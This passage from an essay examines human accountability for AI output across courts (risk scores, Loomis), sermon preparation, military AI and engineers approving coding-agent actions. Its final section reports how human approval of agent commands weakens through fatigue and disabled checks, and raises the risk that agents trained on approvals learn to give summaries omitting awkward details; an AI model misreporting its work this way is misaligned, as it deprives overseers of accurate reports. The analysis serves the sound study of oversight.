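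Practice varies between judges' chambers. For *Artificial Intelligence in Federal Courts* (2026), Jaitley, Linna and colleagues emailed a random sample of 502 federal judges, and 112 replied. Most of those who replied had used AI in their work at least occasionally. About a third allowed it in chambers and nearly a quarter had no official policy, according to Thomsen's *Most Federal Judges Have Used AI for Court Work, Study Finds*. Judges interested in AI may have been more likely to reply, so the true share of users could be lower. Of the respondents, 61.1% had not been offered training or did not know whether they had.

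Some judges go further and disclose how they use AI themselves. Sarah Smith, a state judge in Illinois, requires lawyers to tell their opponents about certain uses of AI, and thought it would be unfair to exempt herself. In her standing order, she explains that she uses AI to help her edit and summarise but never to make decisions, according to National Law Review's *Illinois Judge's Standing Order on AI Use Marks a Shift*.

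England and Wales adopted a stricter rule on checking in October 2026. The Courts and Tribunals Judiciary's *Position Statement on the Judicial use of Artificial Intelligence (AI)* (2026) requires the responsible judge to review, verify and approve "every AI output used in judicial work", as quoted in Legal Cheek's *Judiciary gives AI cautious thumbs-up (but draws line at robot judges)* (2026). Sir Colin Birss, who wrote the position statement, used ChatGPT in 2023 to write part of a judgment. He said then that he took full personal responsibility for it and already "knew the answer and could recognise an answer as being acceptable".

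That condition is sensible for language models, because a judge who knows an area of law can tell whether a paragraph about it is right. But American judges have long used another kind of software, whose answers they cannot recognise as right.

### *State v. Loomis*

A risk score estimates how likely a defendant is to miss a court date or commit another crime. Judges may see one when they set bail, which decides whether someone waits for trial at home or in jail, and again at sentencing. Most scores come from fairly simple statistical methods that are much older than language models.

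In 2013 prosecutors in La Crosse, Wisconsin, accused Eric Loomis of driving the car in a drive-by shooting. He denied it but pleaded guilty to two lesser charges, fleeing from an officer and driving a car without its owner's consent. A report for his sentencing included scores from COMPAS, a commercial program that rated him a high risk on all three of its scales. The trial judge mentioned the scores when he ruled out probation, and he sentenced Loomis to six years in prison.

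Loomis argued that this violated his right to due process. He could not test the program's accuracy because its maker, Northpointe, kept the weighting of the factors secret. He also objected that the scores described groups of similar people rather than him, and that the program took his sex into account.

The Wisconsin Supreme Court rejected Loomis's appeal in July 2016. It reasoned that he could check the facts behind the scores, since they came from his own answers and his criminal record. It held that a judge may consider a score but may not use it to decide whether to imprison someone or for how long. Nor may a score be the "determinative" factor in deciding whether an offender can be supervised safely in the community. The judge must give other reasons that independently support the sentence. Loomis's judge had given such reasons, and had said he would have imposed the same sentence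 without the scores.

The court also required sentencing reports to carry written warnings about COMPAS:

- its method is a trade secret;
- it relies on data about groups;
- nobody had yet validated it on Wisconsin's population;
- some studies had asked whether it overrates the risk posed by minority offenders;
- its designers meant it for prison and probation services rather than for sentencing.

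The test has the same weakness as laws that cover only "solely" automated decisions. Suppose a judge is torn between probation and a year in jail, and a high score leads her to choose jail. She can honestly list the seriousness of the crime and the defendant's record as independent reasons. But she was still undecided after considering both, before she saw the score. The score determined the outcome, but no one could tell that from her written reasons, and she may not know it herself.

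### What happens when judges see a score

A randomised trial can show the effect of a score without asking judges what influenced them. Kosuke Imai and colleagues ran one in Dane County, Wisconsin, and published the results in *Experimental Evaluation of Algorithm-Assisted Human Decision-Making* (2023). They studied the Public Safety Assessment, which adds up points for nine factors such as age, earlier convictions and missed court dates. Its formula is public, unlike that of COMPAS. The judge received the assessment in a random half of 1,891 cases and decided the rest without it.

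The assessment made little difference overall to the judge's decisions or to whether people missed court or were arrested again. There was weak evidence that it led to more lenient decisions for women and stricter ones for men it rated as risky.

Some of the same researchers, led by Eli Ben-Michael, compared the judge's decisions with the assessment's recommendations in *Does AI Help Humans Make Better Decisions?* (2025). The judge required cash bail in about 25% of cases with or without the assessment. The judge's decisions matched its recommendation about 70% of the time when the judge could not see it and about 75% when the judge could. Seeing the recommendation did not make the judge's decisions measurably more accurate. Following the recommendations automatically would generally have led to worse decisions than the judge made alone, largely because it would have required cash bail from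 more people for whom it was unnecessary.

In an experiment reported in Ben Green and Yiling Chen's *Disparate Interactions* (2019), 554 members of the public recruited online read short profiles of real defendants and predicted how likely each was to miss court or be arrested again. Even those who saw a risk score predicted less accurately than the score alone. They could not tell how accurate their own predictions or the score's were. They also used the score in ways that raised their risk estimates for Black defendants and lowered them for white ones.

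The difference between the experiments probably comes from what each person knew. Green and Chen's participants saw much the same facts as the software, so they had little to add. A judge in Dane County also had a police account of the arrest and could hear from both sides. This is only one county, and the judge there may have been unusually good or sceptical, but the contrast supports the earlier point that reviewers help when they know something the system does not.

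A risk score can also change how much weight people give to risk. In a 2021 experiment with 2,140 participants, Green and Chen asked some participants to predict risk and others to decide whom to release. Seeing a score made people who were deciding on release more sensitive to increases in risk, and this shift increased the racial disparity in detention by 1.9%. A judge has to weigh the chance of a new crime against the job and home that a defendant may lose in jail, and may give too much weight to the chance of a new crime if only that has a score. The effect was small, though, and lay people in an online study are a poor substitute for judges.

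### Checking a citation and checking a prediction

A lawyer can check a citation in about five minutes by finding the case and reading the passage. Checking all 60 citations in the Flycatcher brief would have taken five hours, and the 14 invented cases would not have turned up in the first search. A lawyer can find out before she signs whether a case is real, and anyone else who checks will get the same answer. It is therefore fair to hold her fully responsible for a fake case, whether a person or an AI supplied it.

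A judge cannot look up whether a defendant will commit another crime, and seeing what one defendant does after release tells her little about the accuracy of a risk tool. If a tool accurately gives 100 defendants a 30% risk each, about 30 of them will commit another crime if released. A judge who keeps one of them in jail never finds out whether he would have done so. If she releases him and hears no more of him, she has still learned almost nothing about the tool, because about 70 of the 100 were going to stay out of trouble anyway.

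A judge hears about her mistakes only when she releases someone she should have jailed. If she releases a man with a high risk score and he kills someone, the newspapers will report the score and name her as the judge who disregarded it. They won't report that she jailed a man who would have gone back to work without harming anyone. A judge who worries about blame therefore has a reason to follow high scores and ignore low ones. Having to sign the decision is supposed to make her careful, but it also adds to this pressure.

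A judge could not obey England's rule that she verify every AI output if an output were a prediction about a defendant. She can still verify some of the facts behind the prediction. If a score counts two missed court dates, she can ask about them and may learn that the defendant was in hospital for one. She can also find out whether he now has an address and a job, which the formula ignores. These checks take minutes, like looking up a case, and it is reasonable to blame a judge who skips them.

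Only someone with records of thousands of cases can check whether a risk score is accurate. A court administration can compare released defendants' scores with whether they reoffended, as researchers did with the sepsis alerts that no single doctor could assess. It will know less about people whom judges detained, but it could still discover that a group with a predicted risk of 30% reoffends at 15%. The Wisconsin court let judges continue using COMPAS but warned them that nobody had done this check in their state.

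A proposed federal rule would require courts to test machine-generated evidence for reliability when no expert witness presents it. The proposal has drawn objections, and officials are close to shelving it, according to Law360's *Judiciary Stuck In AI Rulemaking Rut As Attys, Judges Protest*. Even if adopted, the rule would not cover risk scores used in bail hearings or sentencing, because the federal rules of evidence do not apply to those proceedings.

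## Sermon preparation and the churches' rules

Giving a sermon is a final decision even though the preacher signs nothing, because it commits the preacher to those words in front of a congregation. Preachers are also better placed to check AI output than the people in most of the cases so far. They usually have several days, can change every word, and can look up most of the facts in a draft. Yet many clergy object to AI-written sermons even when the preacher has checked them carefully, because they believe preachers should prepare the sermon themselves and that approving a finished text is no substitute.

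### What preachers ask the software to do

During a busy week, Naomi Sease Carriker, the pastor of a Lutheran church in Burnsville, North Carolina, gave ChatGPT that week's Bible reading and a few blog posts she admired. It produced a 900-word sermon in less than 30 seconds. She thought the sermon was "really good", but using it felt wrong, and she did not preach it, according to WYSU's *We asked clergy if they use AI to help write sermons*, a report by NPR and Religion News Service. She does use AI to start a draft or write its conclusion.

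A photo caption in Christianity Today's *Young, Educated, and Urban Pastors Are Most Likely to Use AI* (2026) describes a service in Bavaria "created entirely by ChatGPT". Most uses are more modest, such as looking for commentary on a passage or sketching an outline.

Other preachers ask for criticism of what they have already written. A young pastor who tried ChatGPT for six months suggested in Christianity Today that preachers could use it to check whether their words might unintentionally offend people with different politics. This use leaves the most to the preacher, because she writes the sermon before involving the software. She could ask which paragraph is hardest to follow, for example, and ignore the answer if she disagrees.

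Two surveys from late 2025 give very different pictures of how many pastors use AI. Lifeway Research, part of the Southern Baptists' publishing house, telephoned 1,003 American Protestant pastors between 2 and 24 September. In its report, *Pastors' Views on Artificial Intelligence* (2026), 10% called themselves regular users of AI for ministry and 32% said they were experimenting. Another 56% were not using it, including 18% who were intentionally avoiding it.

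The research firm Barna surveyed 442 Protestant pastors online in December, and only 13% said they did not use AI. According to Barna's *New Research*, half used it for brainstorming, 36% for research on biblical or theological topics, and 24% to write or edit sermons.

Pastors' use of AI can't have changed that much in three months. Lifeway made each pastor choose one description of their use, so a pastor who had twice made a poster with AI may have answered that he was waiting to see better examples. Barna reported use task by task, which may have reminded pastors of occasional uses. Pastors who answer online surveys are probably more comfortable with technology than those who answer the phone. Barna also did its research in partnership with Gloo, which makes technology for churches.

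Barna's 24% is the most useful figure on sermons, since Lifeway asked about ministry in general. But it combines writing with editing, so it could cover both Carriker's 30-second draft and a simple grammar check. It also doesn't establish a trend. Barna says sermon writing with AI has "nearly doubled" since early 2024, but the earlier figure, 12%, is the share of pastors who said they were comfortable with it. As Barna acknowledges, comfort and use are different, and some pastors who now use AI may still feel uncomfortable about it.

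A third survey found that 61% of pastors used AI weekly or daily. CBN's *Majority of Pastors Use Artificial Intelligence in Sermon Prep* presents this as a figure for sermon preparation, but the figure covers AI use of any kind. One of the two organisations behind the survey sells AI courses to pastors.

### Advice from the churches

Most churches that have addressed AI offer advice, without penalties comparable to those that courts impose on lawyers for the documents they sign. The advice ranges from avoiding AI altogether to using it freely and giving credit.

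Benjamin Eggen, the pastor of a Reformed Baptist church in Bulle, Switzerland, had few staff, and AI at first "seemed like the perfect deal" to him. In *Are AI's Promises of Productivity Worth the Risks for Pastors?* (Eggen, 2025), he describes a friend in Togo who writes sermons by hand and looks up words in a printed concordance, and asks whether his friend is missing anything vital. Denison Forum's *Should churches use AI?* (2026) summarises his answer as a case against pastors using AI at all. According to that summary, even summarising commentaries and studying Hebrew or Greek words help pastors grow, so they should not hand these tasks to AI.

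The Ethics & Religious Liberty Commission (ERLC) of the Southern Baptist Convention, the largest Protestant denomination in the United States, has a 39-page guide called *The Work of Our Hands*. According to Christianity Daily's *ERLC Issues Caution Against Reliance on AI in Sermon Preparation*, the guide lets AI "assist the pastor in preparation" but never replace his calling to preach. Southern Baptist churches govern themselves, so the commission cannot enforce the guide.

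A pastor who wanted to follow the guide could study the passage before turning to AI, and would then have a view of their own to compare with the output. The radiologists who accepted wrong ratings in the mammogram experiment saw the software's suggestion while they were still forming their own judgment.

Jason Thacker, the guide's main author, also drafted the Brentwood Statement of June 2026, a newer Southern Baptist statement on AI in ministry. Its preamble urges Christians to resist "efficiency and convenience at any cost" (Lifeway, 2026).

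Brian Cederquist, a Baptist pastor in Grand Rapids, Michigan, compares AI to an intern who can gather material, organise it and suggest wording but does not know the church. In *AI Guardrails for Pastors* (Cederquist, 2026), published on the website of the General Association of Regular Baptist Churches, he writes that the intern "must be supervised, corrected, and verified", and that the pastor remains responsible for every word. In his view, AI use goes too far when a tool "shapes conclusions rather than assists clarity".

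Comparing AI to an intern is useful, but the comparison has limits. Judge Neals had a human intern, and an opinion with invented quotations still went out in his name. Supervision is also harder when the intern can produce a whole sermon in 30 seconds, because the pastor can easily accept its conclusions along with its wording. And a church takes on interns partly to train them, but trainees don't learn to do research if software does it for them. Mirante (2026) raises this concern about future church leaders as well as preachers in *Using AI Ethically in Sermon Preparation*.

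Rabbi Daniel Bogard of Central Reform Synagogue in St. Louis teaches other rabbis to use AI. He told WYSU that arguing with it over a text helps him understand the text better than he would alone. He compares this to *chavrutah*, the Jewish practice of studying texts in pairs and debating their meaning, but says the deeper purpose of *chavrutah* is to understand your partner and yourself. A rabbi cannot get to know software as he would a fellow student.

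The Church of Jesus Christ of Latter-day Saints comes closest to a rule about the text itself. It allows content from AI if the speaker says where it came from.

Pope Leo XIV invited the priests of Rome to "resist the temptation to prepare homilies with artificial intelligence" when he met them on 19 February 2026, according to the transcript, *Meeting with the Clergy of the Diocese of Rome* (2026). A homily is the sermon at a Catholic Mass. "Prepare" could cover research as well as writing. However, Leo was answering questions rather than making law, and he set no penalty.

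### Can the preacher catch the mistakes?

Language models sometimes invent biblical quotations. A preacher can catch these by looking them up, as easily as a lawyer can catch a fake case. Pastors seem to know they need to check. In the Lifeway Research survey, 84% were concerned that users must edit AI content on the assumption that it contains errors, which was the most common concern on the list.

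A careless preacher is less likely to be caught than a careless lawyer. Opposing lawyers search a brief for mistakes because finding one helps their client, while a congregation usually hears a sermon once and has no text to check. But a wrong date in a sermon does much less harm than a fake case cited in a court order.

Interpretation is harder to check than quotation. For example, Christians have long disagreed about Paul's instruction that women should be silent in church, and no reference book can settle the matter for all of them. Baptist Press reports that in Barna's December survey, 60% of pastors wanted AI to explain the major interpretations of contested passages without choosing between them, while only 10% wanted it to name the correct one.

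An AI can sensibly list scholars' interpretations and leave the choice to the pastor, who can check what each group of scholars believes. But a list of three interpretations may omit a fourth, and a pastor who doesn't know the subject won't notice. An insurer's doctor who reads only a summary of a patient's file has the same difficulty.

Daniel Copeland, Barna's vice president of research, told Baptist Press that if thousands of pastors rely on the same tools, they may converge on "the same quick, easy answers". A preacher could not detect this by checking their own sermons, because each sermon could be accurate even as preaching in general became more uniform.

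### What does the congregation think it is hearing?

*The Pastor's Public Ministry and Generative AI*, on the website of the pastor-training group 9Marks, warns that presenting AI text as your own is "a form of plagiarism." In Lifeway's survey, 59% of pastors shared a similar concern, and 62% worried that users do not disclose AI's part in their work.

If churchgoers believe their pastor worked out the message himself and he didn't, they have a stronger complaint than an author whose work was stolen. "Plagiarism" is therefore not quite the right word, because it suggests that the author is the main victim. It would be worse for the pastor to read out a touching story from the draft about his father's death when his father is alive. He would be lying even if he had checked every Bible verse in the sermon.

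Smaller uses need less disclosure. Hardly anyone expects a preacher to mention the spell checker or the website that supplied the date of a Roman census. People do expect the argument and the stories to be the preacher's own unless he says otherwise. The Vatican's *Antiqua et Nova* (2025), a document on AI from two of its departments, similarly advises that the use of AI in education and research should be "transparent and never misrepresented".

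A pastor also can't assume that his congregation would approve. In an online survey of 1,200 American Protestant churchgoers in September 2025, 44% approved of pastors using AI to help prepare sermons and 43% opposed it, according to Christianity Daily's *3 in 5 Churchgoers Concerned About AI’s Impact on Christianity*. The pastor could ask his own congregation whether they approve, and tell them what he uses AI for.

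### What the preacher loses by saving time

Leo XIV compared the mind to a muscle that dies without use. Several of the Protestant writers make a similar argument about spiritual growth. The ERLC's guide objects to using AI to "short-circuit" the process of maturing and becoming wise, according to The Christian Post's *ERLC warns against use of artificial intelligence to write sermons*. Brad East, who teaches theology at Abilene Christian University in Texas, told NPR that "the drudgery is part of the point", because he doesn't want people to preach from scripture without studying it themselves.

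No study cited in this debate has measured whether preachers get worse at their work after using AI. The closest evidence is the Polish colonoscopy study, which later work did not confirm. It is still plausible that preachers get worse, since a pastor who stops writing sermons gets less practice at it. But working out what a passage means for a congregation teaches a preacher more than searching for a word does. Eggen's friend in Togo has a concordance that already spares him from reading the whole Bible to find one word, and few people would say this has stunted him.

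The main argument for using AI in sermon preparation is that it saves time. Some clergy told WYSU's reporters that AI lets them spend more time counselling people or sitting with the dying. East sets out this case fairly in an article for Christianity Today before rejecting it. He notes that most churches are small and poor and that their pastors are exhausted.

If those pastors need relief, sermons are a poor place to start using AI. Barna found that pastors consider preaching and teaching among their most meaningful tasks, but spend most of their time on events, volunteers, staff and administration. Suppose a pastor spends ten hours a week on the sermon and fifteen on administration, and AI could halve the time spent on either. Using it for administration would save him seven and a half hours, compared with five for the sermon, without reducing his practice at preaching.

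So far, the smallest churches do not seem to be gaining the most from AI. Lifeway Research found that 28% of pastors at churches with fewer than 50 people were ignoring it, the highest share for any church size. At churches with 250 or more people, 15% of pastors used AI regularly, compared with 6% at churches of 50 to 99. Pastors with the least help may not have time to learn to use it.

### Personal witness

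The objection from personal witness would remain even if AI made no mistakes and the pastor told everyone he had used it. Leo XIV told the priests that giving a true homily means "to share the faith", that AI can never do this, and that parishioners want to see their priest's own experience of knowing and loving Christ. If a sermon is testimony, one from something without that experience is worth less even if it is more eloquent, much as a court would not accept a well-written statement from someone who was not at the scene.

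Paul Hoffman, a pastor in Middletown, Rhode Island, questions whether AI can account for what a preacher knows about a congregation. "Do they know about the miscarriage?" he asked of AI in an interview with WYSU's reporters. A pastor could type such things into a chatbot, but that might betray a confidence. Even with all the facts, the software would not have visited the couple in hospital. Better models may therefore do little to address his concern.

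The strongest reply is that people often use other people's words sincerely. A woman who sings a hymn about grace at her husband's funeral means it, although someone else wrote it two hundred years ago. A preacher might likewise read an AI draft, find that it says exactly what she believes, and preach it with conviction. Carriker asked why the Holy Spirit couldn't work through AI, a question that evidence cannot settle.

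A preacher who has studied the passage and knows what she wants to say can assess a paragraph suggested by AI, as Sir Colin Birss could when he used ChatGPT for part of a court judgment. If she has not yet decided what the passage means, she may easily mistake the first persuasive draft for her own view, particularly when she is writing the night before the service.

### Haven't preachers always borrowed?

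Preachers have long borrowed from others. In *On Christian Teaching*, Augustine wrote that people who speak well but cannot compose may memorise and deliver somebody else's sermon, provided they do so without deception. From 1547 the Church of England issued books of homilies for clergy to read aloud, partly because many could not be trusted to preach their own. Today's pastors read commentaries every week. As Copeland told Baptist Press, commentaries carry "potential bias or blind spots" too, and trained pastors know how to weigh one against another.

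This history shows that a preacher doesn't have to write every word, but it doesn't justify hiding the source. Augustine ruled out deception, and English parishioners knew they were hearing an official homily. A writer for The Gospel Coalition Canada describes a case that didn't involve AI, in which a pastor lost his post after an elder discovered he was downloading sermons from a supplier and preaching them as his own.

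AI is also harder to check than a commentary. A commentary has a named author whose beliefs the pastor can look up, and a fixed text that other scholars can review. A chatbot may blend several traditions without naming them and answer the same question differently the next day. A pastor can reduce the problem by asking for sources and reading them, but that means doing much of the research himself.

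Disclosing the use of AI does not answer the worry about the preacher's growth. A dispute in Egypt raised the same worry without involving AI. In 2016 the ministry that oversees Egypt's mosques told imams to read out a standard written sermon on Fridays, to keep extremism out of the pulpit. Nobody was deceived, but senior scholars at Al-Azhar, the country's leading centre of Islamic learning, rejected the plan. They argued that imams who relied on a script would become shallow thinkers, less able to argue against extremists. The same objection would apply to an imam who openly read out a sermon written by ChatGPT.

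A good rule for preachers would therefore be to reach their own conclusion first, check whatever AI adds, and tell the congregation about any help that people would not expect. They could still use AI for research and to criticize a finished draft. Eggen's position is stricter, and seems too strict for tasks like finding a half-remembered verse. The rule allows AI to write a full draft only if the preacher had already reached a conclusion before asking for one. Only the preacher knows that, so a church can recommend the rule but could hardly enforce it.

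### The same principle applied to weapons

Leo's request concerned a task that priests control completely. The Catholic Church wants stricter limits on weapons, based on the same belief that only a person can bear moral responsibility. In *Antiqua et Nova*, published in January 2025 under Pope Francis, the Vatican states that people who make decisions with the help of AI bear "ultimate responsibility" for them, and that those who follow its results are responsible for the power they have delegated.

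That principle is fair to a preacher who has several days and a Bible at hand. But if it were the only principle, an officer who has twenty seconds and cannot see how the software chose a target could become a moral crumple zone. The document partly guards against this by calling for accountability at every stage of a decision, including from developers and managers, and for systems whose workings users can understand. It doesn't say how much time or information the last person needs before others may fairly blame them.

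The document is also relevant to the risk scores that judges see. It urges caution about letting algorithms judge people by their past behaviour, and says that algorithms must not exclude mercy or "the hope that people are able to change". A score based on old convictions takes very little account of such change, which a judge can consider by asking whether the defendant now has a job and an address.

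The Vatican describes weapons that find and strike targets without direct human intervention as a "cause for grave ethical concern" because they lack the human capacity for moral judgment. It repeats Pope Francis's call to prohibit their use. It also argues that they make war easier to start, which undermines the principle that war should be a last resort.

Leo went further in his first encyclical, *Magnifica Humanitas*. An encyclical is a formal letter in which a pope sets out church teaching. He signed this one on 15 May 2026, and the Vatican published it ten days later, according to the Holy See Press Office's *Encyclical Letter “Magnifica Humanitas” of Pope Leo XIV* (2026). He accepts some military uses of AI but asks for three things in paragraph 200, as summarised by the American bishops in USCCB's *Magnifica Humanitas and Warfare in the Age of AI* (2026) and by Katolsk.no (2026), a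 Norwegian Catholic site:

- people must be able to trace each decision through a clear chain of responsibility to a human being;
- human beings must control decisions to use lethal force;
- countries must agree on a shared framework that curbs the arms race and protects civilians.

For the second, Leo asks for "effective, self-aware and responsible human control" and rules out leaving the decision to "opaque or automated processes", as quoted in Human Rights Watch's *Vatican Urges Strict Regulation of Artificial Intelligence in War* (2026). "Effective" resembles the causal power that Sterz and colleagues require of a reviewer. "Self-aware" suggests that the person must know what they are doing, and someone who approves a name every twenty seconds may not.

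The word "opaque" could cover software that only recommends targets, a category the draft treaty in Geneva leaves out. If an officer approves a building as a target because of a ranking that nobody can explain, he has arguably delegated the decision to an opaque process even though he pressed the button. The strike on the Minab school does not meet the first requirement, because the public still cannot trace the decision to anyone.

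The encyclical applies less clearly to an air-defence system that fires by itself at incoming missiles. A strict reading of the ban on automated processes would force the base to wait for a person to decide, and everyone on it might die. A more practical reading would count the limits the commander sets for the night as human control. The business jet is the harder case because the system would have killed people nobody had decided to kill.

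Leo's reasons go beyond accuracy. In a passage the USCCB quotes, he says that moral judgment "cannot be reduced to calculation" because it involves conscience and recognising the other as a person. He adds that attacking people without seeing their faces lowers the moral threshold of conflict. The squad leader in Kirkuk held his fire because he saw panic in a young man's face. But artillery crews killed people they could not see long before AI, and an analyst watching drone footage may see more of the victims than those crews did.

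This argument is harder to defend in war than in church. Priests who write their own homilies may produce some dull ones, but insisting on a human decision in war could lead to more deaths if a future weapon mistook civilians for soldiers half as often as human crews do. The families of the dead might not be consoled by knowing that a human conscience had been involved. For now, the choice between accuracy and human control rarely arises, because the argument from accuracy, on which Anthropic relied, also supports human control.

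### Reactions to the encyclical

Human Rights Watch, which has campaigned for years against autonomous weapons, placed the encyclical in a long line of papal appeals to regulate them. David Scheffer, the first American ambassador for war crimes issues, also welcomed it, writing in *The Pope’s Mandate on AI Is a Moral Safeguard for Our Times* (Scheffer) that the world badly needs "a powerful voice of reason and of justice".

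Gregory Reichberg, a philosopher at the Peace Research Institute Oslo, supports the three requirements and agrees that AI can weaken its users' critical judgment. But he told Katolsk.no that a lower threshold for using force is not always bad. In Rwanda in 1994, no country would risk its soldiers to stop the genocide, and he asked what might have happened if autonomous weapons had been available.

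His example supports remote weapons better than autonomous ones. A drone flown from another country would also have kept the intervening soldiers out of danger, and a person would still have decided on each attack. That person's judgment would have been essential, because many of the killers were civilians with machetes who lived among their victims and looked like them. Making it easier to go to war would also help governments with worse reasons for starting one.

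The most controversial sentence in the encyclical was about just-war theory rather than AI. The theory is a set of tests, developed by Augustine and Thomas Aquinas among others, for when a war is justified and how armies may fight it. In paragraph 192, Leo wrote that it has "all too often" been used to justify any kind of war and is "now outdated", though he kept the right to self-defence in the strictest sense. *‘Magnifica Humanitas’ and the Just War Theory*, an essay by the Catholic media group Word on Fire, objects that Leo's only authority for the claim is a footnote citing an encyclical by Francis, which gives no meaningful explanation either.

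The objection also has some force for AI. An officer who controls lethal force needs standards to judge by, and the theory's tests for how to fight also appear in the laws of war. The Vatican itself relied on the test of last resort a year earlier, when it argued against autonomous weapons in *Antiqua et Nova*. Leo's demand for human control would be stronger if he had said which of the old tests still apply.

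Vice President JD Vance, a Catholic, and House Speaker Mike Johnson have both cited just-war theory in reply to Leo, but without attending to its principles, according to America magazine (2026). They were answering a separate remark, that God is never on the side of those who "today launch bombs", so they disagree with him about whether a war can be just, not about whether a machine may choose its targets. Someone could agree with Vance about just war and still accept all three of Leo's requirements for AI. Hegseth's assurance that "humans make decisions" already sounds like the second requirement, and publishing the Minab report would be a step toward meeting the first.

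## Software engineers who approve the work of AI agents

A software engineer may have to approve dozens of an AI agent's actions in an afternoon, whereas a preacher who uses AI approves one sermon a week. An agent is a program that uses a language model to carry out a task in many steps, such as reading files, running commands and writing code. Engineers allow or refuse individual actions while the agent is working, and they review the finished code before it goes into the product.

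### One change, from request to release

Suppose an online shop sometimes applies a discount code twice, and an engineer asks Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, to fix the bug. The agent reads the code and may propose a plan, which she can accept or reject. In the manual setting, it then needs her approval each time it writes to a file or runs a command in bash, a program that runs typed commands, according to Anthropic's *Auto mode for Claude Code*. She approves an edit to the checkout code, then a command that runs the tests, then another edit.

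A dangerous request can look almost the same as a harmless one. The agent might ask to delete a database and rebuild it so that it can test the fix from a clean start. This does no harm if the database is a practice copy on the engineer's laptop. But if her settings point to the shop's real database, approving the request would delete customers' orders.

Once the tests pass, the agent opens a pull request, a proposal to add its changes to the team's shared code. An AI reviewer may comment on it. A colleague reads the changed lines and either approves them or asks for corrections. Someone then merges the pull request, which adds the changes to the shared code, and the team releases the new version to customers. If the fix causes trouble, the team can undo it with another change, called a revert.

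Approving an agent's actions and reviewing its code are separate decisions, and neither can replace the other. A colleague who reads forty faultless lines of code can't tell from them that the agent deleted a database while working. An engineer who allowed only harmless edits may still have let in a wrong discount formula. A team can usually revert a merge but may not be able to recover a deleted database, so approving one of many permission requests can be harder to undo than approving the merge.

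### How often people say yes

Users approve 97% of Claude Code's permission requests, according to Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026). Most of these requests are probably for routine commands that anyone should approve, so the high rate doesn't prove carelessness. To find out how people handle requests they should reject, Anthropic had 1,053 paid testers work on coding tasks and replaced the text of one request in each session with a clearly dangerous command, which would not run if approved.

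Only 143 testers, or 13.6%, rejected the command. An automatic check that Anthropic built to replace most of these requests blocked 937 of the same commands, or 89%. The testers caught only six of the 116 commands that the check missed.

Testers rejected about 17% of the dangerous commands that came early in a session, but only about 5% of those that came after 50 or more other requests. If Anthropic chose the timing at random, the number of earlier requests is the most likely explanation for the drop.

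Anthropic published these figures to justify making the automatic check the default, so it had an interest in the result. The testers worked in a test environment, and an engineer whose own files are at risk may read more carefully. But the testers also knew someone was evaluating them, which tends to make people more careful. The article gives no figure for how often the check blocks safe commands.

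The same users reject 39% of the plans that Claude Code proposes. Engineers probably reject many of these because they want a different approach rather than because they spotted a danger, so the two rates don't measure the same thing. But the rejections suggest that people will disagree with the agent when it asks about something they have a view on. The engineer has her own idea of how to fix the discount bug, and a plan is short enough to compare with it.

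### Why frequent requests weaken attention

Engineers call the problem approval fatigue, which Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* describes as people no longer paying close attention to what they approve. Suppose one request in 500 is dangerous and each takes 20 seconds to read properly. An engineer would have to read for almost three hours to catch one dangerous request. Reading the other 499 would not change her decision, so she learns from experience that "approve" is the right answer.

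Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi (2026), in *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop*, describe several other ways that agents weaken human oversight. The user must supervise the agent while trying to finish her task, and each request for approval interrupts her. The agent also produces plans, commands and explanations faster than she can read them. She gradually loses track of what it has done, so when it asks to delete a folder, she may no longer know what the folder contains.

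Mitchell and her co-authors share a concern also raised in medicine, that people who rely on a machine lose the skills they need to supervise it. The psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge called this an irony of automation in 1983. Much of the paper's evidence comes from other kinds of work, such as writing essays with a chatbot, so the loss of these skills among engineers is a reasonable worry but not an established result.

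The paper also suggests that the problem could reinforce itself. If a company trains its agent on users' approvals, and tired users approve whatever is easy to skim, training may reward confident summaries that leave out awkward details. The paper presents this as a risk and does not show that it has happened.

Anthropic reports that 62% of Claude Code users have at some point switched off its permission checks or told it not to ask again about commands. A quarter of interactive sessions start with the checks off. A rule that requires a person to approve every action can therefore lead to actions running without any human approval.

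### Code review at a firm that doubled its output

In June 2025 the chief technology officer of a mid-sized software company told its engineers to use AI to double the number of pull requests they merged within a year. *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) studied the records of 802 of the company's developers from January 2024 to April 2026. The average number of pull requests an active developer opened each month rose from 21.2 in early 2025 to 44.3 in April 2026, when the company labelled about 90% of pull requests as AI-written. The typical pull request had also grown, from 35 changed lines to 61.

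Because the company had also gained developers, the total number of pull requests rose 3.1-fold, while the number of people reviewing them rose only 1.5-fold. AI reviewers filled much of the gap, as the share of pull requests they covered rose from about 19% to 84%. The share that at least one person reviewed fell from 89% to 68%, and the share on which a reviewer wrote a comment fell from 39% to 21%.

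Those percentages hide how much the total grew. For every 100 pull requests before the change there were about 310 afterwards, which gives roughly these numbers:

| What human reviewers did | Before (of 100) | After (of 310) |
|---|---|---|
| Wrote at least one comment | 39 | 65 |
| Approved without a comment | 50 | 146 |
| Did not review it | 11 | 99 |

People commented on more pull requests than before, so they had not given up on reviewing, but the number of pull requests that nobody reviewed rose about ninefold. Approvals without a comment are harder to interpret, because a reviewer may read the code closely and find nothing wrong, and the records do not show how long anyone spent reading.

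He and colleagues found that their measures of quality were fairly stable. The share of pull requests merged fell from 91% to 85%, which they treat as roughly flat. That share is weak evidence of quality, because the standard for merging may have become easier to meet. Reverts made up a slightly smaller share of pull requests than before. Developers were 5.3 percentage points more likely to open a bug fix in the week after an AI-written change than after another change. They were also 4.8 points more likely to open a new feature, so they seem to have been busier in general, not just with repairs.

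This is decent evidence that the code did not suddenly get much worse, but weak evidence that it was as good as before, because a team reverts only the mistakes it notices. If the new discount formula overcharges each customer by two pence, nobody may notice for a year. He and colleagues had no data on outages, undiscovered defects, or how hard the code will be to maintain. Reviewing code also teaches engineers how their colleagues' parts of the product work, and a count of reverts does not measure whether they still learn this.

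The figures could also have stayed stable because much of the old review had caught few serious errors, or because the AI reviewers caught the same ones. The study does not show which explanation is right. It covers a single company, which was keen on AI and did not limit spending on it.

### Is the problem AI code or too much code?

Review at this company became thinner because there was much more code to review, not because reviewers approved AI-written code without scrutiny. He and colleagues compared pull requests by the same author in the same month, allowing for size. The AI-written ones were about as likely as the others to get a human review. After the target was set, they drew about 9% more comments and took about 20% longer to get from the first review to a decision.

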